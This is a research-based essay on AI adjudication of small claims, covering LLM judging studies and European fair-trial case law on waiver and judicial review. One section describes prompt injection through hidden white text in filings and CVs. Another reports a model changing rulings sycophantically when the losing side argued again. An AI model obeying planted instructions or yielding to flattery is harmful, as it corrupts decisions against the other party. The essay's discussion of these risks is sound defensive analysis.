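Early research mostly measured how often programs agreed with courts. In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that a program had predicted the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases with 79% accuracy, using the text of the court's judgments. Predicting an outcome from a judgment is much easier than deciding a case, because the judge writes the account of the facts after working out whom to believe and which facts matter, so the account already contains clues to the result. A system deciding the decorator's claim would have only the two statements,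 the emails and the photographs.

### Rules, precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. A decision-maker who followed only the law would respond to the precedent and ignore how the defendant was portrayed.

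In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed. The professional judges were influenced by the portrayal but not by precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked. The result for the judges is imprecise because only 31 took part, about eight for each version of the case.

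In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same researchers tested newer models on a more technical question. US federal judges had decided which of two states' laws governed a claim about a car accident, some by applying a fixed rule and others a flexible standard that left more to their judgment. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture that Posner gave in April 2026, the judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, while the AI models made none. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had perfect scores.

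The researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, but under the flexible standard, a judge who gave an unexpected answer may have been using the discretion that the standard allowed. The comparison is therefore less damaging to the judges than it looks. It is still good evidence that AI can apply a clear rule to settled facts, which is what a court would need to decide a claim over a delayed flight when the airline has no arguable defence.

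In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance the law against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide justly. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the litigant or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

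In the parking case with the asthma attack, for example, a model told to follow the law would probably uphold the driver's penalty, while one told to do justice might cancel it. But the second model might also cancel the penalty of a driver who was merely late for a job interview. A court could add an exception for medical emergencies to the instructions, but it would have to anticipate every other circumstance that deserved an exception.

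Posner doubts the value of rigid rule-following even when it is accurate. He noted in his lecture that law students also apply the law this way, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A litigant might answer that a student who never misreads the rule is better than a judge who sometimes does, at least in a dispute over £300. Posner and Saran concluded in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that the legal system should use AI to support human judgment instead of trying to replicate it entirely.

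Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. This is usually an advantage, since a tenant's chance of recovering her deposit should not depend on which judge hears her case. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If one judge in a hundred misapplies the deposit rules, about 1% of tenants are at risk, but if a single AI system decides every case, the same error puts every tenant at risk until somebody notices. The court could then correct the system everywhere at once, which it cannot do with judges.

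### Repeated and reworded cases

A model can be accurate on average and still give different answers to the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in November 2026 with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

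Much of a gap like this is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The single-try figure is the better guide to how many people would receive a wrong decision from a court, since each person gets only one decision. The consistency figure is closer to the chance that four tenants with almost identical claims would all receive the right decision.

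The exam does not test law, so its percentages are not error rates for courts. Kelly and colleagues also kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, which makes failures more common than on typical easy questions. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the percentages, because the best evidence in many small claims is a photograph, such as one of a burned worktop or a badly painted wall. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models longer to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

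In a working draft, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi (2026) tested language models as interpreters of legal language. He found their judgments highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer from the output. A court could fix and publish all three, but litigants would still word their claims differently, even if the underlying disputes were the same.

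The order of the evidence can also affect an AI's decision. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases from an earlier study of people. The tests varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first, and whether the model had to give an interim view of guilt. Order had a robust effect on GPT-4o's decisions and a weaker one on GPT-5.2's. Prompts designed to remove the bias did not do so reliably. These results are a reason to doubt that AI is free of human bias, but because judges are susceptible to similar effects, they do not suggest that AI is worse than a judge.

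### The better advocate

Courts hear both sides partly because an argument may reveal something the judge would have missed. A judge must therefore be open to persuasion, but the result should not depend on which side has the more skilful advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far AI decisions depend on the quality of the advocacy.

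The researchers chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all. The researchers then gave 20 model set-ups the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, always by different advocates. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half its contests if argument quality made no difference.

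Their measure of persuadability for two advocates is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of contests each advocate wins out of n. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is 50 / 200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the better advocate's win rate. A score of 0 means that each won half the contests, and 0.5 means that one won them all.

Every set-up was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of contests. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the parties, and ran a separate test in which a model first decided without any arguments and was then given arguments only from the side it had ruled against.

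| Model deciding the case | Win rate of the strongest advocate against the weakest | Result changed when the order was reversed | Result changed after a one-sided argument | The same, with the model's earlier decision included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
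| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano probably failed to distinguish good arguments from bad ones, although its win rate alone makes it seem hard to persuade. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its decision more than half the time, and most one-sided arguments swayed it. A court that chose the model with the lowest persuadability score could therefore choose one of the worst.

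Some of the changes may not have been caused by the order of the arguments, because a model can also give different answers to an identical prompt. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro with longer reasoning gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Its 11% reversal rate is within that range. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the range is only 3% to 6%, so its 18% reversal rate probably does reflect the order of the arguments. A court could cheaply guard against the effect of order by running every case in both orders and sending it to a judge if the results differed.

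The last column of the table shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision far more often when the prompt included that decision followed by an argument against it. Suttle and Lillis connect this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. A court that let the loser ask the same system to reconsider would need to hear from the winner too.

Legal content explained part of the advocates' success. An advocate model given a summary of the arguments from the real appeal beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, but it won only 51% to 68% of the contests in each. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive. The AI judges had put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance, so their ratings are not a firm standard for judging the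 models.

The number of arguments affected different models' decisions in opposite ways. The side that made more points won 55% to 59% of contests judged by the four Qwen set-ups, but 43% to 45% of those judged by Gemini 3 Pro. Litigants could learn which style won more often under a court's system and adapt their documents to it.

These were difficult appeals, and Suttle and Lillis expect competent decision-makers to reach the right answer in straightforward cases whatever the advocates write. They did not test the same arguments on human judges, who may be just as responsive to good advocacy. The results matter most for hard cases that a court has wrongly sorted as simple. The advocates were all chatbots, so the results suggest that in such a case a person using an older free model could be at a real disadvantage against a company using a newer one.

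### Reasons that do not explain the result

A losing party needs reasons in order to understand and challenge the decision. AI can produce plausible ones, but Posner said it was "not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for its decisions. He sees a similar gap between how human judges publicly justify their decisions and how they reach them. Models learn from the published justifications, so they may reproduce the style of legal reasoning without the process behind it.

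*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a small August 2026 study of European Court of Human Rights cases, offers some evidence of this gap. Three people assessed the models' reasoning, and its comprehensiveness had almost no relation to whether the model had predicted the court's decision correctly (the correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The scores were fairly reliable, since the assessors disagreed about whether a step of reasoning was present in only 11 of 240 instances. But with only 60 scored answers, the study could have missed a modest relation, and comprehensive reasoning is not necessarily sound.

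Models are also unreliable at grading legal reasoning. In the same study, AI graders were consistent with one another but not with the human assessors. A court therefore could not rely on a second AI system to confirm that a decision was sound.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports worse results from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. The models, including GPT-4.1, averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. One examiner said of a model's written judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Those models are now well behind the best available, so their marks are a poor guide to what current models can do. The examiner's comment still matters for any court that relies on a litigant in person to spot mistakes in an AI decision.

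### Differences between groups of litigants

The most relevant study of bias for small claims is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026), which describes a tool that helps people check whether a creditor has met the requirements for a default judgment. The researchers took 155 cases and replaced the defendant's name throughout the file with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White women and men. They ran each case eight times. Accuracy differed between groups by at most 0.76 percentage points, and statistical tests ruled out a difference of more than two points.

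This result is reassuring, but the task was narrow. The tool checked specific facts and had to cite passages from the documents, which left little room for prejudice. It could be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally if its mistakes tended to help one and harm the other. The researchers also recommended testing other details, such as addresses, which can reveal much about a person's background.

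Bias could also favour one type of party. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a September study from Duke University, compares 26 models with people on 25 questions about whether someone had behaved reasonably. Courts often apply this test, for instance to decide whether a shop took reasonable care to keep its floor dry. The models' answers generally followed the human ones but were more uniform and more favourable to governments and corporations. The models also occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

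That tendency would matter in most of Lord Sales's categories. Benefit claimants are always in dispute with a public body, and consumers are usually in dispute with a company. The study does not establish that the models were wrong, because the public's view of what is reasonable is not always the law's. Judges might also be more favourable to public bodies than the public is. Researchers would have to put the same questions to judges to find out.

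Bias can also favour individuals. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (March 2026) reports that models were less susceptible than people to the halo effect, in which irrelevant advantages such as high social status influence judgments of guilt or punishment. They were more susceptible than people to the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of people because somebody has wronged them. The results also varied between models and between runs, so one overall score for bias would hide these differences. Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally refused to answer.

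### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives both the parties' documents and the court's instructions as text, so a dishonest litigant could try to hide an instruction in a document. White text on a white background is invisible to a human reader, but software that extracts the text may pass it to the model. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes hidden instructions in academic papers, theses and many CVs. In almost all of the CVs, the instruction was to recommend the candidate. No comparable study has measured how often hidden instructions appear in court filings or how often they would change a decision.

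A court could catch the crudest attempts by comparing the text stored in each file with the text visible on the page. This comparison would not catch visible sentences that addressed the AI system directly or imitated the court's instructions. The court would have to test its system with such documents before using it, and again whenever the supplier changed the model.

### What nobody has measured

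Holli Sargeant's August 2026 review covered 45 AI tools already in the justice system, of which only seven had any publicly available evaluation data, according to Legal Futures. Many of the performance claims, such as shorter processing times and satisfied users, came without a published method. The evaluations focused on efficiency and did not measure whether people were treated fairly, understood what had happened or had good reason to accept the process.

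Sargeant also analysed more than 3,800 queries that over 1,000 people sent to a legal tool based on GPT-4. In 70% of them, the person gave no facts about their situation. Most of the experiments on AI judging begin with a complete and orderly summary, often prepared by a researcher or another model. A court's system would have to begin with whatever the tenant or the decorator had typed, and nobody has measured how much worse its decisions would then be.

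There is also little evidence on how well AI resolves disputed facts. Bessis and colleagues asked models to weigh conflicting evidence, but only in short written scenarios. The study of default judgments used real files, but the defendants in such cases have not responded. None of these experiments required a model to decide which of two people was lying about a conversation, or to question a live witness. Not seeing a witness's face might matter little, because people are poor at detecting lies from a witness's manner, but losing the chance to ask an unexpected follow-up question could matter much more.

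HMCTS could test an AI system on closed small claims. Researchers would take a random sample, remove the judgments, and give the original files to the system and to two judges working separately. If the system disagreed with each judge about as often as the judges disagreed with each other, that would be encouraging, and a panel of senior judges could examine the disagreements without knowing who had made each decision. To distinguish reliably between a system that is wrong in 3% of cases and judges who are wrong in 5%, the researchers would need about 1,500 decisions from each. They would also need recordings of the hearings, because much of the evidence in a small claim is what the parties tell the judge in person.

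## Letting the parties agree to an AI decision

Lord Sales's first route would let AI decide a case if the parties agree. A litigant might accept this, knowing that the AI makes mistakes, to avoid a long wait for a judge. Hilborne reported that Lord Sales relied on the "recognised place" of informed waiver in the article 6 case law. The cases support him best where businesses with lawyers choose private arbitration, in which someone outside the courts decides the dispute. They give much less support to a court offering an AI ruling to a tenant without a lawyer.

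### The Strasbourg conditions for a waiver

People can give up fair-trial guarantees expressly or by their conduct. The European Court of Human Rights' *Waiver of the guarantees of a fair trial*, a guide to its criminal cases, sets four conditions:

- the person must act of their own free will;
- the waiver must be unequivocal;
- it must come with minimum safeguards, in proportion to the importance of the right;
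- it must not conflict with an important public interest.

The court applies a similar test to arbitration clauses in civil disputes. The waiver must be "free, lawful and unequivocal", in the translation on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2018). People must also be able to foresee what they are giving up, which is why Lord Sales spoke of informed waiver.

*Deweer v Belgium* (1980) concerned whether a butcher accused of overcharging had freely given up his trial. A prosecutor ordered him to close his shop within 48 hours. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the shop would stay closed until a court gave judgment, unless he paid 10,000 Belgian francs to settle the case. He paid under protest. The European Court held that he had given up his trial under constraint, in breach of article 6. It accepted that the prospect of a trial makes many people willing to settle, and saw nothing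 wrong with that pressure. But the closure threatened to cost the butcher far more than the settlement, and the low settlement sum made the offer even harder to refuse.

In *Suovaniemi v Finland* (1999), the parties to a business arbitration accepted an arbitrator despite knowing the facts that later led them to call him biased. The court held that their waiver was effective, partly because lawyers had represented them throughout. It left open whether anyone could waive the right to an impartial judge in ordinary court proceedings.

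Whether a party has a lawyer can affect whether a waiver is valid. In *Pfeifer and Plankl* (1992), an Austrian criminal case, a judge asked a defendant, without his lawyer present, whether he objected to being tried by two judges who were legally disqualified from his case. He did not object, but the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not a valid waiver, because a layman could not fully appreciate what the question involved. A litigant without a lawyer who had to choose between an AI system and a judge would be in much the same position.

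*Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018) involved two athletes who had lost at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Adrian Mutu, a footballer, owed Chelsea more than €17 million after the club dismissed him for taking cocaine. Claudia Pechstein, a speed skater, had received a two-year doping ban. Her sport's governing body required competitors to accept arbitration, so her only alternative was to give up her career. The European Court of Human Rights therefore treated her arbitration as compulsory. As Wolters Kluwer's *How the European Court for Human Rights Interferes in (Sports) Arbitration* explains, compulsory arbitration must provide every article 6 guarantee, but people who freely choose arbitration can waive some of them.

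The court treated Mutu's arbitration as voluntary because he had not shown that every club would have insisted on arbitration. But he had objected to one of the arbitrators, so he had not unequivocally waived his right to an independent tribunal. The court found the sports tribunal independent enough in both his case and Pechstein's. It ruled for Pechstein only because the tribunal had refused her a public hearing, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *The procedures followed by the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2018).

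All these cases involved human decision-makers. The Finnish parties gave up their objection to one possibly biased person, a smaller concession than giving up human judgment altogether. The public-interest condition could exclude some disputes even if both sides wanted AI. Two parents, for example, might prefer a quick AI ruling on where their child should live, but the child would not have agreed to it. A waiver only removes an objection under article 6, so Parliament would still have to give a court the power to issue AI decisions.

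### Vos on consent and cost

In three speeches during 2026, his last year as Master of the Rolls, Sir Geoffrey Vos distinguished AI decisions that people had agreed to from those they had not. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, given in February, Vos (2026) expected people to accept machine decisions in minor disputes because they would be faster and cheaper. He thought most people would accept rougher justice in a dispute about £50 than in one about millions. He said humans should make the final decisions affecting people's lives, "at least unless they have accepted some other method of determination in advance". He left open whether people should be able to agree to AI decisions in criminal cases or appeals.

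In *AI in Arbitration*, Vos (2026) predicted in June that businesses would be cautious at first but that "money will probably prevail". This did not unduly worry him, because parties to an arbitration already choose their own procedure, and he distinguished this from imposing a machine's decision on people in court. By August, he was saying that resisting autonomous judicial decisions made without the parties' "fully informed consent" was essential to the rule of law. He also thought that AI could probably never be an "independent and impartial tribunal" under article 6, but acknowledged that others disagreed.

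Vos's distinction works well for a construction company that can afford either kind of arbitrator. It is less convincing for people with little money. He expects them to consent because AI is cheaper and faster, but the cost and delay of a human decision could also leave them with no real choice.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of arbitration, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The firm also quotes an AAA official as saying "no one can force you to do it".

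The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and its website describe the process:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and a case that the parties had already agreed to bring to the AAA goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side submits its arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries.
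3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and the parties can object.
4. The AI analyses the main issues, taking account of the arbitrator's comments, and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. After that, the arbitrator can correct only slips such as calculation errors.

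The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the AI's role inconsistently. Under its rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, but *AI Arbitrator*, its public web page, says the tool does not decide cases on its own and mainly analyses and summarises. In the terms used for the decorator's invoice, the tool recommends an outcome. Because that falls short of AI adjudication, even this well-known example does not test the arrangement Lord Sales described. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the human arbitrator changed.

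By March 2026 the AI Arbitrator had not produced an award. One reason was that both sides have to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Simson (2026) reported in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* that lawyers were excited about the tool but many did not want to go first. The slow start may simply reflect a new product in a narrow market, but it also suggests that people with good lawyers and a real alternative don't rush to accept even a supervised AI decision.

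The AAA now advertises cases that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. In February it gave a larger time saving, from 60–75 days down to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). There were no awards then, so those figures must have been forecasts. If both sides use all their time, the deadlines in the rules add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks. Only five of those days are for the award, and a faster decision-maker can do little to shorten the other 40. AI could save far more time in the County Court, where most of the delay comes from waiting for a hearing.

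The fee alone is more than the decorator's £900 invoice, so this model would have to be much cheaper to handle small claims. The AAA nevertheless expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, where one side often has much less bargaining power.

### Enforcing an AI system's award

If the decorator and the café owner agreed privately to let AI decide their dispute, English law might not treat the result as an arbitration award. Kessler argues in *Can AI be an arbitrator?* that the Arbitration Act 1996 would probably not recognise it because of the Act's wording. One section, for example, makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it on the arbitrator's death. The parties could still contract to accept the AI system's answer. But if the owner then refused to pay, the decorator would have to go to court, which he had tried to avoid, and sue her for breach of contract.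 That claim would be simpler than his original one.

Vos saw no objection in principle to fully automated arbitration, but thought the bigger question was what would happen when it went wrong. He suggested that a losing party might challenge the award as contrary to public policy. In Canada, the Quebec Superior Court has already set aside an award in which AI produced the reasoning, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. An explicit agreement to use AI would weaken such a challenge but may not defeat it. Amy Schmitz, an American law professor, told Bloomberg Government that US courts might not enforce an award that no human had approved. California's Senate voted in January 2026 to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

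### An AI ruling this week or a judge in a year

Suppose the tenant whose landlord kept her £400 deposit can have an AI ruling this week or see a judge in a year. She thinks a judge would be 95% likely to order repayment and the AI system 85% likely. On average, the judge is worth £40 more to her. But she has to borrow £400 for the deposit on her next flat, at 30% annual interest, so each month of waiting costs her £10. She would choose the judge only if the wait were under four months. A tenant with savings might choose the judge even if the wait were longer.

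Her consent is probably valid under existing case law. The ordinary pressure of litigation does not invalidate consent under *Deweer*, and nobody imposed the delay to make her agree. Article 6 gives her a right to a hearing within a reasonable time, but the Strasbourg court has usually found breaches only after delays much longer than a year.

That is a low standard for a public court. The state runs the court and decides how many judges to pay for, so it also controls the delay that makes its AI system attractive. If the tenant would choose a judge whenever one was available soon enough for the money to be useful, she is accepting AI only because of the delay. HMCTS could check for this by comparing courts. If 30% of claimants chose AI where the wait for a judge was three months and 80% did so where it was a year, many people would be accepting AI only to avoid the wait.

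The landlord has to agree too, and he has little reason to, because he keeps the £400 while the tenant waits and she may give up. Defendants who owe money often benefit from delay, so a system based on agreement may not help the claimants who most need a quick decision. A court could penalise defendants who refused AI, but then their consent would not be free either.

Voluntary schemes can still work. England's deposit protection schemes adjudicate only if the landlord and the tenant both agree, and many do, even though the decision is final. But the adjudicators are human, and when the scheme holds the deposit, the landlord gains much less from delay.

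### Consumers and standard terms

An online furniture shop could put an AI clause in the terms that customers accept at the checkout. A customer whose table arrived cracked would have agreed to an AI decision months earlier, without reading the clause or expecting a dispute. Her agreement would satisfy Vos's February requirement that people accept another method in advance, but it would hardly be the fully informed consent he demanded in August.

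Under *Mutu and Pechstein*, whether her agreement is voluntary depends largely on her alternatives. If other shops sell similar tables without the clause, she is closer to Mutu, who could not show that every club would have insisted on arbitration. If every broadband company adopted the same clause, a customer who needed the internet for work would be closer to Pechstein. A voluntary agreement can therefore become compulsory in practice as a company's competitors copy it.

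English law already protects consumers from most such clauses. A term that sends a consumer's claim for £5,000 or less to arbitration is automatically unfair and does not bind the consumer. If Kessler is right that an AI decision is not arbitration under the 1996 Act, that rule might not cover an AI clause. The consumer would then have to rely on the general fairness test in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, under which terms that hinder legal action may be unfair. Parliament could remove the doubt by making a consumer's agreement to an AI decision valid only if made after the dispute arises.

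### Companies that know how the system rules

A parking company with 10,000 claims a year would soon learn how an AI system tends to decide them, while each motorist would see only one decision. Suppose half the claims rely on photographs, and the company wins 70% of its claims before judges, with or without photographs. The AI system also favours the company in 70% of cases overall, but in 80% of those with photographs and 60% of the rest. If the company offers AI only in the photograph cases, and every motorist accepts, it wins 7,500 claims instead of 7,000, even though the AI system would favour it no more often than judges do if it decided every case.

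The company might not have to wait for real decisions. The AAA already offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to predict an outcome from one side's documents. According to Quinn Emanuel, the AAA hopes this will reassure people sceptical of the tool. A company with many similar disputes could also use such a simulator to learn which ones to send to AI and which arguments work best.

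Publishing the system's results for each type of claim would help advice charities warn motorists, but few motorists would look them up. A stronger rule would make the company choose AI or judges for a whole class of claims, for a year at a time, before it knew which claims it would bring. Each motorist could still insist on a judge. The rule fits Lord Sales's suggestion that parties agree on a "class of dispute". The court would have to define the classes, because the company could otherwise choose them to suit itself.

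### An acceptable human alternative

Parties have a real choice between AI and a judge only if the wait for a judge is reasonable. The courts could set a limit, perhaps six months for a small claim, and stop offering AI decisions wherever the usual wait was longer. That would deny some people a quick ruling they wanted, but it would also prevent the Ministry of Justice from cutting judges and then treating the resulting demand for AI as proof that the public preferred it. The median small claim takes 41 weeks to reach trial, so under a six-month limit many courts could not offer AI decisions at first.

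Choosing a judge should not raise a party's court fees or count against them when the court awards costs. A party who does not reply to the offer should get a judge, because silence is not an unequivocal waiver. The judge should not know who refused AI, in case the judge finds the refusal unreasonable. The court would also have to arrange independent advice for litigants in person, since a tick-box form would give them no more protection than the defendant had in *Pfeifer*.

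People also need time to think. Vos observed that AI can reach a decision in seconds but people may take days or months to accept it. The tenant could have 14 days to withdraw her agreement, as long as the system had not yet ruled. If she could withdraw after the ruling, she could escape any decision that went against her.

Informed consent is harder to arrange. The tenant would need to know how often the system wrongly rejects claims like hers, how often judges do, and whether she could appeal. HMCTS cannot give her an error rate, because nobody has tested an AI system on a representative sample of English small claims. Until somebody does, she cannot give the fully informed consent that Vos requires, even if the wait for a judge is short.

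## AI as first decision-maker, with review by a human court

Under Lord Sales's second route, an AI system would decide the case first, without needing the parties' agreement, and a party who disliked the result could take it to a human court. Hilborne reported him as saying that Strasbourg case law already accepts "specialist administrative decision-making" if judges supervise it appropriately. Planning inspectors and council housing officers work on this basis.

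Sir Geoffrey Vos, who insists on the parties' consent, would probably object wherever AI replaced a judge. He also doubts that a machine can be an "independent and impartial tribunal". Under the case law Lord Sales relied on, however, the first decision-maker does not have to be such a tribunal if the reviewing court is.

### How review can make up for a defective first decision

The European Court of Human Rights developed this doctrine in the early 1980s, in cases about professional disciplinary bodies. It accepted that a state may let such a body decide first for the sake of flexibility and efficiency. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6* sets out the present law, which a court could apply to an AI decision in five steps:

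1. Ask whether the decision determines a person's civil rights or obligations. If it does not, this part of article 6 does not apply.
2. Ask whether the first decision-maker meets all the requirements of article 6. An AI system might fail because a government department controls it, or because it holds no public hearing.
3. If it fails, ask whether the person can go to a court that does meet the requirements and has "full jurisdiction". In principle, this means the power to examine every question of fact and law that matters to the dispute.
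4. If the court's powers are narrower, ask whether its review is sufficient anyway. This depends on the subject of the decision, the procedure that led to it, and what the person is complaining about.
5. Check that the court answers the person's decisive arguments, and that it can quash the decision and either replace it or send it back.

Under the fourth step, a court can have "full jurisdiction" without being able to rehear the case, so the name is misleading. In fields such as planning and gambling regulation, the Strasbourg court has accepted review by judges who can overturn an irrational finding but cannot substitute their own view. It expects closer scrutiny when the dispute is about a simple fact, and more readily accepts lighter scrutiny when the first procedure had many of the safeguards of a trial.

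In *Chevrol v France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that France's highest administrative court had not exercised full jurisdiction, because it had treated a minister's opinion on whether a treaty applied as binding and the person affected could not challenge that opinion. A judge who accepted an AI system's technical finding because nobody in court could test it would be doing much the same.

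In *Plazzi v Switzerland* (2022), the authorities let a mother take her child abroad before the father could ask a court to stop her, and the Swiss courts then lost their power over the case. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach because the matter was not urgent enough to justify letting her leave first. An AI order to evict a tenant would raise a similar problem if it took effect before a judge could consider it.

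### Disputes about policy and disputes about facts

*Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995) is the leading planning case. A council ordered a farmer to demolish two brick buildings that had no planning permission. He appealed to an inspector, who lacked full independence because the environment secretary could take the case away from him. The High Court could correct legal errors and irrational findings, but could not form its own view of the planning merits. The Strasbourg court held that this review was enough because the inspector had followed a procedure much like a court's, planning calls for specialist judgment, and the farmer did not dispute the main facts in the High Court.

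In *Runa Begum v Tower Hamlets* (2003), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the same approach to homelessness. Ms Begum refused a flat the council had offered her, saying that drugs and racism made the area unsafe. A council housing manager reviewed the offer and found it suitable. The manager worked for one side of the dispute, and the county court could hear an appeal only on a point of law. The Lords still upheld the arrangement. They thought Parliament could leave such questions to experienced officials, because the facts were part of a wider judgment about sharing out scarce housing.

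The European Court of Human Rights accepted limited review of an even plainer question of fact in *Fazia Ali v United Kingdom* (2015). The council said it had sent Ms Ali a letter warning her of the consequences of refusing a home, and she said she had never received it. A council officer decided that she had, and no court considered the question afresh. The European Court noted that the housing scheme covered "a multitude of small cases" and aimed to help people in need economically and fairly. If officials had already inquired thoroughly into the facts, a court did not have to hear the witnesses again. This is probably the most useful precedent for Lord Sales, since supporters of an AI benefits system could justify it in the same way.

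But in *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), limited review was not enough. Ms Tsfayo had claimed housing benefit late and needed to show a good reason for the delay. The review board that disbelieved her included councillors from the council that would have had to pay. A judge could quash the board's decision if it was irrational, but could not hear her evidence and decide whether she was telling the truth. The Strasbourg court found a breach of article 6. Deciding whether to believe her took no special expertise and involved no wider policy question, so there was no good reason to leave it to a body so closely connected with her opponent.

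*Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v Portugal* (2018) extended this concern to professional discipline. Portugal's judicial council had punished a judge for misconduct, partly because of a dispute over whether she had called an inspector a liar on the telephone. Portugal's Supreme Court checked whether the council had acted lawfully, but would not establish the facts for itself or hold a public hearing. The European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note 223* (2018) records that the court found a violation because the review was limited and there was no public hearing. The court reasoned that a disciplinary penalty is a punishment, so the facts matter as much as the law.

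These cases depend heavily on whether there is a good reason to defer to the first decision-maker. An inspector knows planning policy, and ministers answer to Parliament for that policy. Neither reason applies to an AI system deciding whether a tenant burned a worktop. *Fazia Ali* suggests that limited review of a disputed fact can be acceptable within a welfare scheme, but the court relied on a thorough inquiry by officials. An AI system that read one form and gave an answer would not have made such an inquiry. It would at least have to ask follow-up questions and let the claimant respond to the evidence against her. Nobody knows whether the Strasbourg court would treat training on past decisions as equivalent to an official's experience, because people made the first decision in all these cases.

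### Which of Lord Sales's fields fit

The doctrine supports Lord Sales's proposal much less for low-value civil disputes than for regulatory, planning and welfare decisions. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), a criminal case, the Strasbourg court held that the possibility of an appeal did not excuse a trial court's lack of impartiality. It reasoned that the allowance it had made for disciplinary bodies should not weaken article 6 in the ordinary courts. An appeal court can sometimes remedy a particular unfair trial, but a state would find it harder to defend a small claims court designed to fall short of article 6 than a system that lets a planning official decide first.

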